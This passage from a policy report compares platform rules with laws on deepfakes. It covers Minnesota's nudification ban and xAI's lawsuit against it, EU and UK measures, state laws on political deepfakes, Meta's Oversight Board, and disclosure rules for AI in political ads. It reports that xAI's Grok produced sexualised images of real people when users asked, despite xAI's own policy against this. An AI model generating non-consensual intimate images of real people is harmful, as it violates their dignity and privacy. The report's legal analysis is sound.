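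xAI had also made the problem harder for itself. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, Musk said Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". A company that allows this has to tell imaginary adults from real ones in every image, whereas one that blocks all nudity does not.

### Minnesota's ban, element by element

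Minnesota legislators introduced their bill on 26 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, ten months before X released the feature. A House committee heard it on 19 February 2026, when three women testified that a man they had known and trusted had used such a tool on their photographs. One said he had done the same to more than 80 others. The House passed the bill on 23 April and the Senate on 29 April, by a combined vote of 197 to 1. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

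The table sets the enacted text, the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, beside xAI's 2026 rule.

| Element | xAI's rule (2026 version) | Minnesota's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Undressing real people, or altering their likeness to put them in an intimate or sexual context | Images or video that realistically show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show |
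| Who bears the duty | The user | Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service |
| Trigger | Using the service to make such an image | A user nudifies an image with the service, or the service does it for them |
| Required action | Do not make the image | Do not allow it, do not do it for a user, and do not advertise a tool that does it |
| Exemptions | Consent, as xAI describes its rule | Tools that need the user's own substantial technical or artistic skill |
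| Enforcement | xAI, by suspending or closing accounts | The attorney general, with up to $500,000 for each access, download or use; the person shown can also sue |

The act does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Lawmakers separated nudification apps from programs like Photoshop through an exemption for skill, which applies when the user has to do substantial creative work. A company that sells a one-click tool cannot use the exemption.

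The definition of "intimate part" comes from the state's criminal law on sexual conduct and is broad. It includes the inner thigh, as law professor Jeff Kosseff pointed out in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*. An earlier version of the bill from the Minnesota Legislature used a definition from a different statute.

Under the act, a company is liable regardless of consent or what it knew or intended. A firm that tries hard to block these images is still liable if a user manages to make one. People shown in the images can claim up to three times their actual losses, as well as punitive damages. Penalties the state collects fund services for crime victims.

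### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and on 29 July asked for an emergency order to stop it. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the delay as the reason: xAI had waited nearly three months after the signing, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

On 4 September, Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law until the case ended. He again cited the delay, found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and said the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on First Amendment grounds, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

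xAI appealed the same day and did better. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while it considers the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). No newer ruling had appeared by early December. The ban was therefore in force for about two months, and no judge has yet explained whether it is constitutional.

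xAI's main argument is that the ban is too broad. It says the law covers pictures with no nudity in them, has no exception for political, artistic or medical images, catches pictures that the subject agreed to, and punishes companies that forbid nudification and enforce the rule. It also argues that narrower laws on sharing such images already exist. Because the ban depends on what an image shows, xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny.

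The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered each point in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On nudity, the office argues that the harm lies in showing a part of the body that the person had chosen to cover, so Grok putting a fully dressed person in a Speedo differs from photographing a swimmer who chose to wear one. On consent, it argues that adults who want a nude picture can take one. On parody, it argues that the ban reaches only images realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, and that anyone can still make a satirical picture with Photoshop. The state compares laws on sharing to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. Under those laws, victims must first find the images, and more than half do not know who made them.

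The answer on parody is one of the weaker ones, because the realism test applies to the body part and not to the whole scene. A picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman can be an obvious parody and still show a realistic chest. The only reply on consent is that people have other ways to make consensual images, which concedes that the law covers them. The ban is also hard to call content-neutral, as the state does, because nobody can tell whether a tool breaks it without looking at what its pictures show.

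xAI's weakness is evidence. To strike down a law as a whole on free-speech grounds, a challenger has to show that its unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. xAI gave examples, such as politicians in a reflecting pool or a boxing ring, but no estimate of how many lawful images the ban would stop. The figures it did give in its complaint help the state: in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. xAI also concedes that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping the spread of fake nudes made without consent, and the First Amendment does not protect sexual abuse images of children.

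Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments, chiefly because the ban ignores consent and the company's state of mind. He also thought Minnesota had a stronger legal position than California, which had lost much of a law on election deepfakes, because intimate images are easier to regulate than political speech. On 18 August, the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued that the ban goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but took no position on the injunction.

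xAI also cited its own rule to show that it already forbids what Minnesota wants to stop. The state replied that xAI therefore has no standing to speak for users who want to make such images, since the company bans and even sues them. The judge did not decide that point.

*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, after the state's ban took effect, xAI told the court it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and that its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state had risen by more than 10%. xAI's own rules already prohibited nudification everywhere, but they had not led it to disable the capability in other states, though it presumably could have. xAI would answer that a cruder filter also blocks lawful pictures, and the extra moderation may have blocked some.

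### Europe and Britain

The European Union's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. The ban also covers AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, added it to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

The AI Act applies to those who put AI systems on the EU market or use them professionally, but not to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore subject to national criminal law, while the company that supplied the tool is subject to the Act. As in Minnesota, the supplier can be in breach even if nobody publishes an image. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Minnesota's maximum is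 much lower, at $500,000, but the state can impose it for every use.

British lawmakers first targeted the people who use these tools. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, made it an offense in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government brought the offense into force in February 2026, a few weeks after the Grok images appeared. The government had already promised in December 2025, before X released the feature, to outlaw the tools themselves.

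### A broken rule, not a copied one

xAI's January 2025 policy came 19 months before Minnesota's ban took effect and 23 months before the EU's. Those lead times look like a prediction, but the Minnesota text shows little sign of borrowing. Its definition of an intimate part comes from state criminal law, its duty falls on the company and not the user, and its exemption for skill has no counterpart in xAI's policy. Google Play's rule is a closer match because it too applies to whoever supplies the tool. Hanson, though, mentioned app stores only as places where the apps were easy to find. The rule was at most an example of something that had not worked.

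The dates only partly support the conclusion that Grok caused the ban. Minnesota's bill was ten months old when the scandal broke, and the women who testified in February described an acquaintance's use of such tools, which one of them had discovered in 2024. The Center's estimate reached Minnesota lawmakers on 26 March 2026, when RAINN submitted it to a second House committee, and the House voted four weeks later. The estimate may have helped make the vote so lopsided. It is also ordinary for a bill introduced in the first year of a two-year legislature to pass in the second.

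The case is stronger in the EU. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal, in November 2025, sought to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act but did not ban nudification. The European Parliament and the member states added a ban in 2026, after the Grok images. In Britain, Parliament had created the offense before the scandal, so the scandal can at most have affected when the government brought it into force.

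In 2025, OpenAI and xAI both prohibited sexual images of real people in their terms, so someone who had read only the policies would have had trouble guessing which company would set this off. The difference was that xAI's Grok would produce such images when asked. The EU's ban now applies to every supplier, including those whose products had followed their own rules.

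## Fake videos of politicians in ordinary posts

Reddit banned sexual deepfakes more than a year before the first state law against them, but lawmakers acted first on fake videos of politicians. The Texas legislature passed its law on 25 May 2019, and it took effect on 1 September. California's governor signed a similar law on 3 October, which took effect on 1 January 2020. Facebook announced its rule on 6 January and applied it at once, four months after the Texas law took effect. Most people see these videos in ordinary posts rather than in paid political advertising, which has its own rules and laws.

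Platforms already had general rules they could apply to fake videos. In late May 2019, a clip of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, edited to make her seem to slur her words, went viral. YouTube removed it. Facebook left it up but limited its reach, and later said it had done so too slowly, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020). The clip shaped the American debate that year, but it cannot have prompted the Texas bill, which the state Senate had already passed unanimously on 17 April.

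### The first texts

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published in the last 30 days before an election, if the maker's aim is to hurt a candidate or sway the outcome. An earlier text of the bill (Texas Legislature, 2019) covered only videos "created with artificial intelligence". The final version dropped those words, so it covers deceptive videos made by any method.

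An older California law barred campaign material in which someone had pasted a candidate into a picture, or pasted another person into a picture of the candidate, unless the words "not an accurate representation of fact" were printed beside it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) replaced this law for three years with a broader provision on images, audio and video, which still allowed labelled material. Lawmakers later extended the provision to 1 January 2027.

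Under its rule, Facebook would remove a video only if it met two conditions. The editing had to be likely to make viewers think that someone "said words that they did not actually say", and the video had to be a product of AI (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media*, 2020).

| Element | Texas (2019) | California (2019) | Facebook (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
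| Coverage | Video made to deceive that seems to show a real person doing something that did not happen | Image, audio or video of a candidate that falsely seems authentic and gives a fundamentally different impression from the original | AI-made video that seems to show a person saying words they did not say |
| Who bears the duty | Whoever makes the video and has it published | Any person, committee or other entity that distributes it | The user who posts it |
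| Trigger | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, within 30 days of an election | Knowing or reckless falsehood, with intent to harm the candidate's reputation or deceive voters, within 60 days of an election | Likely to mislead an average person, at any time |
| Required action | Do not publish | Do not distribute without a statement that the item "has been manipulated" | Do not post |
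| Exemptions | None listed | Satire and parody; news coverage that flags the doubt; paid broadcasts; Section 230 protection stays intact | Satire and parody; video edited only to omit words or change their order |
| Enforcement | Prosecutors, as a Class A misdemeanor: up to a year in jail | The candidate shown, who can sue for damages or a court order | Facebook, by removal |

The two laws cover more kinds of editing than Facebook's rule but apply in fewer situations. A Texas prosecutor has to prove what the maker intended and can act only on videos from the last month of a campaign. Facebook's rule applied all year and required no proof of intent. But it did not cover fake audio recordings or a fake video of a politician silently taking a bribe. It also still required that the video be made with AI, a condition Texas had dropped seven months earlier.

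None of the three texts would have applied to the Pelosi clip. Its maker used ordinary editing to alter a recording of her real words, so it met neither of Facebook's conditions. The laws might have covered its content, but they applied only near an election, and none was close enough.

### Timing the announcement for Congress

Facebook's rule does not look like a copy of either law. All three use a test based on what an ordinary viewer would believe, a stock legal formula, but they differ on nearly everything else. The timing suggests Facebook was thinking about Congress. On 8 January, two days after the announcement, its policy chief, Monika Bickert, testified at a House subcommittee hearing called "Americans at Risk: Manipulation and Deception in the Digital Age" (written statement, *Testimony of Monika Bickert*, 2020). Newcomb (2020), in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off ‘Cat and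 Mouse’ Game*, described the ban as an effort to show regulators that the company was cracking down before the presidential election.

Bickert wrote that such videos were "still rare on the internet", so Facebook gave up little by banning them two days before she testified about them. Critics at the time made a similar complaint, judging by the title of Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* (2020). Facebook replied that if it removed every video its fact-checkers rated false, people would still find the videos elsewhere without any context, so labels were better for most edited videos.

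Congress did not go on to ban political deepfakes, which is what we would expect whether the rule delayed legislation or had no effect. The deepfake bills of 2018 and 2019 had already stalled, and courts later struck down a state law of this kind on free-speech grounds.

### Twitter's draft and final rule

Twitter developed its rule more like legislation, publishing a draft on 11 November 2019 and asking the public to comment. The draft proposed putting notices on manipulated media, warning users before they shared it, and removing it if it could threaten someone's physical safety or lead to other serious harm. Even if dated from the draft, Twitter's rule came after both state laws.

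Twitter announced its final rule on altered media on 4 February 2020 and began to apply it on 5 March. The three tests were whether someone had significantly altered the media, whether the user had shared it deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. Twitter would usually remove a post that met all three tests and might label one that met only some of them. The rule covered any method of editing, so it could apply to a slowed-down clip.

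Within days, Twitter applied the first known label, marking a video of Joe Biden as manipulated media. Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, had posted the video, and President Trump had shared it. The clip cut off a sentence partway through, so that Biden seemed to predict Trump's re-election. Facebook's rule exempted videos edited only to leave words out, so it did not cover this one.

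### The Oversight Board and the Biden clip

Facebook's rule stayed narrow for four years. In May 2023, a user posted an edited seven-second clip of Biden and his adult granddaughter on the day they voted in the 2022 midterm elections. In the original footage, he placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, at her direction, and kissed her cheek. The edit looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to touch her breast, and the caption called him a pedophile. Another user reported the post, and Meta left it up.

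The Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision on the clip in February 2024. *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) found that the clip did not break the rule, since nobody had used AI and Biden did not appear to say anything, but it called the rule "incoherent". The Board asked Meta to extend the rule to audio and fake actions, and to stop distinguishing between AI and other editing tools. Meta explained that when it wrote the rule, it had considered fake videos of speech the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still true.

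The Board also wanted Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. It reasoned that preventing people from being misled does not by itself justify restricting speech, and that Meta should use the least restrictive measure that works. It also thought removal could add to suspicions of a cover-up.

The Board acknowledged that labels have problems. Meta had given it evidence in an earlier case that labels lose their effect over time, perhaps because people see too many of them. If Meta labeled only a fraction of altered images, users might assume that the rest were genuine, so the Board advised against including photographs yet. Some members dissented from the main result because they thought the Biden clip was false evidence of a serious crime and that Meta should have removed it.

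The rule was so badly drafted that one version contradicted its own purpose. That version covered videos that would mislead people into believing they were made by AI, when the concern was that people would take AI videos for real. The error was on a public page, in a rule that was supposed to protect elections, so few moderators were probably working from the text.

Meta accepted most of its Oversight Board's advice. In April 2024 it announced that it would label more AI-made and altered content and that, from July, it would stop removing videos solely because they were manipulated. California had put a disclosure approach into law more than four years earlier, but there is no sign that Meta was following California.

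### Elon Musk and the Harris clip

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, posted a YouTube video in which an AI-generated voice resembling Vice President Kamala Harris's said things she had never said. He labeled it a parody and included a disclaimer. X's owner, Elon Musk, shared the video there without saying that it was a parody or made with AI.

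X's rules at the time prohibited "media that may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm." Senator Amy Klobuchar said that Musk's post broke this rule, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. X left the post up. Whether it broke the rule is debatable, because the rule required likely harm and many viewers would have recognized a joke. However, evidence in a later court case showed that a sitting governor and a sitting senator had found the video realistic. X had no independent body like Meta's Board to settle the matter, and Musk owned the company.

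California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied on X that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal," according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. In September he signed two bills, AB 2655 and AB 2839. Both were before the legislature months before X failed to enforce its own rule, so they did not begin as a response to that failure. The California Legislature's early version of AB 2655 only made the 2019 provisions permanent. Lawmakers were also thinking of the January 2024 robocalls that used a fake Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home. The Harris clip probably made the bills more urgent, and it gave them a famous opponent, Elon Musk.

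### Where the rules and laws stand

The large platforms have moved away from Facebook's 2020 model. Meta labels altered media and removes it only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on false information about voting. YouTube prohibits manipulated video that misleads viewers and poses a serious risk of egregious harm. Before the 2024 election, TikTok barred AI content that falsely shows public figures making political endorsements. X's written rule still depended on deception and harm when Musk posted the Harris clip. X has since loosened many of its rules and takes a fairly "hands-off" approach, according to FindLaw. It relies heavily on Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. Of these four platforms' rules, only TikTok's requires that a video be AI-made, the condition the Oversight Board had criticized in Facebook's.

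By June 2026, 31 states had laws on political deepfakes. Twenty-eight required disclosure, and three prohibited some deepfakes outright. As many as 29 of these laws came after Facebook's 2020 rule, since only the Texas and California laws predate it. This order is weak evidence of a link, because the same platform rules applied in the 19 states that passed no such law. Most of the laws also date from 2024 or later, when anyone could clone a voice cheaply, and the New Hampshire robocalls are a more plausible cause than Facebook's rule.

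Lawmakers' preference for disclosure matches the one Meta eventually adopted, but they did not need a platform to suggest it. California required a label on doctored campaign photographs before Facebook had any rule on deepfakes.

### Two California laws, two ways to lose

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report during the months before an election. It also required them to label other content and give users a way to report it. Its notice and removal rules were much like those in the federal law on intimate images, with a slightly longer deadline.

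California's AB 2655 failed because of Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws and stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. Deciding whether to take down a post is a publisher's job, so a state law that lets officials or candidates sue a platform for leaving up a user's post treats the platform as a publisher. Judge John Mendez permanently blocked AB 2655 after a hearing on 5 August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) says that the law "violates and is preempted by" Section 230.

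The legislative history of AB 2655 acknowledged the conflict with Section 230, according to X's appeal brief, published by the law firm Cahill. Only Congress can make exceptions to Section 230. The 2019 law had avoided the conflict by putting the duty on the people who distribute a video and stating that it did not affect Section 230. An appeal was still pending in March 2026, when Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group, argued that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment.

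AB 2839 mainly targeted the people who post or repost deceptive content, so Section 230 was not the obstacle. Mendez struck it down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case that Kohls, the satirical site the Babylon Bee and another humorist had brought. His reasoning went in steps:

- The law depended on what a video was about and whether it was true. It also punished fakes that harmed a candidate and allowed fakes that helped one. A law that does this has to pass strict scrutiny.
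- It did not fit an existing exception to free-speech protection. Defamation and fraud laws generally require real injury, while AB 2839 covered content that was "reasonably likely" to do harm. The Supreme Court has held that even deliberate lies can be protected speech.
- California did have a compelling reason. Mendez accepted evidence that deepfakes can influence voters and damage trust in elections.
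- The state had not used the least restrictive means. It could have relied on existing laws such as defamation, limited the ban to lies that actually interfere with voting, or let only the injured candidate sue. AB 2839 let any recipient of a video sue.

He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

AB 2839 was stricter in several ways than the 2019 law it supplemented. The earlier law exempted parody without conditions, while AB 2839 exempted it only with a disclaimer in a set format. Under the 2019 law, the candidate in the video could sue but had to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence. AB 2839 also covered election officials, ballots and voting machines. California's experience suggests that a state can enact a modest political deepfake law, although nobody knows whether the 2019 law would survive the same test.

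One of the alternatives Mendez cited came from the platforms. The challengers' expert had described Community Notes and Grok as "scalable solutions" already in use for flagging misinformation, and California offered no substantial evidence that such tools fail. Mendez did not find that these tools work well, and Musk's post of the Harris clip gives reason to doubt that they do. But under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that milder measures would not be enough, so even a mediocre private tool can count against a law. A platform rule can therefore act as a substitute for a law that legislators have already passed, if a judge strikes the law down partly because companies already do something about the problem.

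### Minnesota's law is still in force

Minnesota went further than California and made spreading some political fakes a crime. Its law, passed in May 2023, covers realistic fakes spread without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The person spreading the fake must know that it is fake or recklessly disregard the possibility. Since 2024 the law has applied in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and after absentee voting begins. A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a state or local candidate who breaks the law can lose the nomination or the office.

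Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's version of the Harris clip, sued in September 2024. They lost their request to block the law while the case went on. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court in St. Louis, upheld that result in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) on 9 February. It held that Kohls could not sue because he labels his videos as parody, so no reasonable person would take them for real and the law does not cover them. Franson could sue, but she had waited more than 16 months to do so, and she had voted for the law.

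The court expressly declined to say whether the law is constitutional. The state's lawyers said that no reasonable person would believe the Harris clip even without a label, but their expert testified that viewers often cannot tell deepfakes from real videos. The state had also filed a declaration from a Stanford professor, Jeff Hancock, arguing that more speech is not enough to counter deepfakes. Hancock had used ChatGPT to help write the declaration, and as a result it cited an academic article that did not exist. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, excluded the whole declaration. The exclusion matters because whether counter-speech works was one of the questions on which California lost.

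X filed its own suit in April 2025, arguing that a platform risks criminal penalties for leaving up a borderline video but faces "no penalty for erring on the side of too much censorship," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s X lawsuit alleges Minnesota’s ‘deepfake’ ban censors free speech*. Critics of the federal removal law make the same objection, which is fair. In July 2025, Provinzino put X's constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal was over and let only the Section 230 claim proceed, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

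That claim failed in December 2025. To challenge a criminal law before anyone enforces it, a company has to show that it plans to do something the law arguably forbids. X had not shown that it was likely to spread deepfakes recklessly and with intent to sway an election, which a company is unlikely to say about itself. Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, reported that the judge found no harm to X that would let it sue. X amended its complaint, and the state asked for dismissal again, arguing that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the Kohls case, which is on hold for possible coordination with X's.

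The Minnesota law has so far survived Musk's challenge (Fortune, July 2026), but only on questions of who may sue and when. No court has yet ruled on whether Minnesota may ban these videos, and the law looks vulnerable if a judge applies Mendez's reasoning. It has some advantages over AB 2839, because it requires intent and lets only officials, the person shown and injured candidates go to court over a video, while California let almost anyone do so. But it also imposes jail time and has no exception for disclosed fakes that are not parody.

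### Why a company can ban what a state cannot

The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies, and it also protects a company's choices about what to carry. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) supported that view in considering Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate political posts. Masnick (2026) describes a June ruling in which the Florida trial judge again treated moderation as protected speech, although the case continues.

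If a state had enacted Facebook's 2020 rule word for word, a court following Mendez's reasoning would almost certainly have struck it down. The rule banned videos because of their content, at any time of year, without requiring intent or harm, even though a label might have been enough. The Oversight Board applied a similar test to the rule and reached a similar view, but its recommendations are not binding, and Meta could lawfully have kept the rule. The Board accepts that a company's responsibilities differ from a state's.

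Even labeling, the milder remedy, is hard to turn from a platform rule into a law. The Board asked Meta to label manipulated media, but when California required parodists to label theirs, Mendez found in his first order, in October 2024, that the state was probably compelling speech. A disclosure law for people who intend to deceive voters might fare better, and the 28 states with disclosure laws are counting on courts to uphold theirs.

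One test of whether a platform's rule served as a draft for a law is whether the two texts agree on most elements. American election law weakens this test. Even a legislature that admired a platform's rule would have to add an intent requirement, a time limit and exemptions to have much chance in court, so the texts would differ. The dates are enough to answer the question for Texas and California, but for the later state laws, researchers would need committee records or interviews to find out whether lawmakers had a platform's rule in mind. Legislatures outside the United States often face looser limits and could copy more.

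Some platform rules are closer than others to what a state may legally enact. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. Meta already removes such posts under its voter interference rule, whether or not they were made with AI. That rule would be a better model for a state law than any company's rule on deepfakes.

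## AI disclosure in paid political advertising

Political ads are easier to regulate than ordinary posts because someone pays for them and the company selling the space knows who. Google and Meta have verified the identity of US election advertisers since 2018, so they could make a known customer responsible for disclosing the use of AI and reject the ad if the customer refused.

### Google's rule and Meta's

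Google announced a disclosure rule for election ads in September 2023, to start in mid-November. *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) requires verified election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous" and placed where users are likely to notice it. Google's examples of content that needs disclosure are making a person seem to say or do something they didn't, and altering footage of a real event or realistically showing one that never took place. Advertisers need not disclose changes "inconsequential to the claims made in the ad", such as cropping, color correction or removing red eye.

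Google's rule applies to ads that create a false impression, whatever tool was used to make them. Axios' *Google to require disclosure for AI in election ads* quotes the company as saying the rule covers "digitally altered or generated" content, which would include content made with ordinary editing software. Google suggested labels such as "this audio was computer generated". Human reviewers and software would check the ads, advertisers could appeal or upload a corrected version, and Google might suspend accounts for egregious violations. The rule covered ads for candidates but not ads on issues such as abortion or climate change.

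Meta announced its own rule, which also covered issue ads, on 8 November 2023 and began applying it in January 2024. Its exemption, for edits "inconsequential or immaterial to the claim, assertion, or issue raised in the ad", seems to be a variation on Google's. The advertiser declares the AI content and Meta adds the notice. In July 2024, Google also began generating the label itself for some ad formats.

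Both companies acted while a federal rule looked possible. *Google to require disclosure for political ads that use AI* (Chapman, 2023) describes two ads from earlier that year. In April, the Republican National Committee released an entirely AI-generated ad imagining a second Biden term, with boarded-up shops and soldiers in the streets. In June, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared fake images of Donald Trump hugging the infectious disease expert Anthony Fauci. In August, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, opened a process that could have led to a rule on deepfakes in ads. Google announced its own rule a month later. The ads may have prompted both the FEC and Google to act, or Google may have wanted a rule in place before the FEC wrote one.

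### Which laws came first

Two states required disclosure before Google did. California's 2019 law applied to manipulated material about candidates whether or not it was an ad, while Washington State's law, which took effect in July 2023, dealt specifically with campaign advertising. Google's rule took effect about 46 months after California's law and four months after Washington's, so its lead time is negative. Texas and Minnesota had also passed laws by then, but adding a label does not satisfy either one.

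Michigan's governor signed a disclosure law on 30 November 2023, about two weeks after Google's rule took effect, and more than a dozen states followed in 2024. Roughly 26 of the 28 states that required disclosure by June 2026 therefore acted after Google's rule. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, gives New Mexico and Mississippi as examples.

### Three statutes beside Google's rule

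The table compares Google's rule with Michigan's law and two from spring 2024, New Mexico's and Florida's.

| Element | Google (2023) | Michigan (2023) | New Mexico (2024) | Florida (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Realistic but false images, video or audio, made by any digital means | Political ads that AI generated wholly or substantially | Ads with AI-made media showing someone doing or saying something they did not | Ads with AI-made content that seems to show a real person doing something that did not happen |
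| Who bears the duty | The verified advertiser | Whoever creates, first publishes or first distributes the ad | Whoever creates, produces or buys the ad | Whoever pays for, sponsors or approves the ad |
| Trigger | A false depiction that matters to the ad's claims | Use of AI, misleading or not | Use of the media without the consent of the person shown | Intent to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue |
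| Required action | A "clear and conspicuous" disclosure in the advertiser's own words | A statement about AI, in a "clear and conspicuous manner" | A set sentence saying that the item is manipulated or AI-generated | A set sentence, with a minimum size or length |
| Exemptions | Edits inconsequential to the claims | Ads with only minor use of AI | Satire, parody and some news coverage | No list of permitted edits |
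| Enforcement | Google, by rejecting ads and suspending accounts | The state, by fines of up to $250, then $1,000 for repeat violations | The state, by fines, with criminal charges for some deliberate deception | The state, by fines or prosecution, with up to a year in jail |

Michigan and Google both use the phrase "clear and conspicuous", but both could have taken it from federal election regulations, which have long required "paid for by" notices to be clear and conspicuous. Under those regulations, a notice fails if "the placement is easily overlooked", which is much the same test as Google's requirement that users be likely to notice the label. A bill that Representative Yvette Clarke introduced in Congress in May 2023, four months before Google's announcement, also required a clear and conspicuous statement about AI in political ads.

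Florida took its format from the same federal rules. Its disclaimer must fill at least 4% of the height of a television picture, the federal minimum for lettering in "paid for by" notices. New Mexico's wording seems to come more from other states' laws. California in 2019 and Washington in 2023 both prescribed the words "has been manipulated", with a blank for the kind of media, and New Mexico added "or generated by artificial intelligence". Public Citizen, a consumer group that was also petitioning the FEC, had circulated a model bill to state lawmakers.

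The most distinctive part of Google's rule is its exemption for edits "inconsequential to the claims". Meta's rule has a close equivalent, but none of the three statutes uses the phrase. Google's rule was therefore probably not the source of these laws, although lawmakers could have taken the idea from it and the wording from elsewhere.

States also have a legal reason to prefer campaign-finance wording. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, the requirement that ads identify who paid for them. Courts might also uphold an AI label that resembles this notice. The analogy is imperfect because a "paid for by" line identifies the speaker, while an AI label describes the content.

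### Two federal agencies, no rule

The FEC took public comments on Public Citizen's petition but declined in September 2024 to write a new rule. It instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies regardless of the technology used. That ban mainly bars candidates and their staff from pretending to speak for a rival. It may well not bar a campaign from running an attack ad under its own name that contains a fake version of its opponent, and it doesn't cover most independent groups. In spring 2025 the FEC lost the quorum it needs to adopt any rule.

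The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, went further in July 2024. It proposed requiring television and radio stations, along with cable and satellite services, to ask buyers whether a political ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, to disclose that on air and in their public files. The proposal did not ban such content or cover online and streaming services. Commissioner Brendan Carr opposed it, and the FCC has not adopted it since he became chairman in January 2025. In February 2024, after the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, the FCC did rule that its restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI voices.

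Congress did not regulate AI in political ads either. A Senate committee approved bills on AI in elections in May 2024, but none reached a vote of the full Senate. The FEC cited the scope of its statute to explain its decision, and the dispute over the FCC's proposal was largely about that agency's authority. Officials did not give reliance on Google and Meta as their reason, so the evidence that platform rules delayed a federal rule is weak. A better test may come soon. In June, Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that Democrats planned legislation on AI in ads if they won in November, and they won.

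Louisiana's law of June 2026 excludes candidates for federal office, probably because federal campaign law preempts state law on federal elections, though other states have taken the risk of covering them. Advertisers spent almost $3 million on Louisiana's US Senate race in two weeks of May 2026, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Google and Meta require a label on a deepfake ad in such a race, but neither Louisiana nor the federal government requires one when the ad runs on television.

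Texas passed the first law on political deepfakes but still has no general disclosure requirement for AI ads. A 2025 bill that would have created one passed the state House but did not become law (Texas Tribune, 2026). In June 2026, the conservative group Citizens for Sanity ran an ad in which a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, wears a dress and sings about transgender children. The state's deepfake crime applies only in the 30 days before an election, and the ad ran long before then. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that the ad drew millions of views online.

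### Counting the ads of 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has the best data on how often advertisers disclose AI. It looks for ads with an AI disclaimer and follows news reports, and its staff flag and check suspicious visuals. It estimates spending from figures from the tracking firm AdImpact.

| Date in 2026 | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
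|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |

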